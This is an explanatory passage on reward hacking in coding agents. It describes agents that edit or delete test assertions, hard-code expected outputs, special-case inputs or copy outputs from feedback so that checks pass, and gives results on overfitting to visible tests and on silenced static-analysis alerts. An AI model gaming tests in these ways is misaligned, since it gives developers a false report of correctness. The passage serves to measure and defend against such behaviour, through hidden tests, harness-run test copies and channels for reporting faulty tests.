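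The measured rate of reward hacking depends on the definition. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts forbidden changes to the tests, even if the program is correct. It also counts copying the expected outputs into the program, but not reading the test files. Counting only wrong programs would give a lower rate.

A deliberately wrong test makes cheating easier to recognise. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used such tests in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. For `sum`, the wrong test might expect 16 for {4, 5, 6} instead of 15. A correct program must fail this test, so an agent that makes it pass has cheated. The instructions forbid changing the tests or writing code for particular inputs, and tell the agent to stop and explain if it cannot complete the task. An honest agent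 can either stop and explain or submit a correct program that fails the test.

Programs can also fit the visible tests too closely without any attempt to cheat. Liang and colleagues counted how many programs passed all the visible tests but failed the hidden ones:

| What the model received | Passed visible tests | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Task and all visible tests | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |
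| Task, then raw logs of failures | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
| Task, then structured report | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |

Passing the visible tests was a less reliable sign of correctness when the model had used those tests. This may be partly because the additional programs that passed were for harder tasks, where mistakes are more common anyway. Using the tests was still worthwhile, since far more programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests. The pattern is similar with static analysis. Steering interrupted DeepSeek-V4.1-flash with an alert in 354 cases. In 64 of them, a working, secure program replaced an insecure one. In another 28, the alert disappeared and the program worked but was still insecure, sometimes because of an unrelated weakness.

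Hidden tests are the most common defence. The special-cased `sum` fails when a hidden test uses another array. Gehring and colleagues kept the private tests separate partly because a model could otherwise copy expected outputs from the feedback into its next answer. The harness should also run its own copy of the tests, so that deleting an assertion has no effect. LLMLOOP is less strict with generated tests. When one fails, the model may change the program, the test or both until they agree. This did not distort the reported results, because the model could not access the hidden tests, but a user without such tests would have no protection.

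Another defence is to give the agent an acceptable alternative to cheating, such as a way to report that a test is wrong. Unlike a rule against changing tests alone, this also helps developers find faulty tests.

Hiding tests from the model does not help with errors that the tests don't cover. If none of the hidden tests makes `sum` overflow, training on their results does not favour a version that handles large totals correctly.
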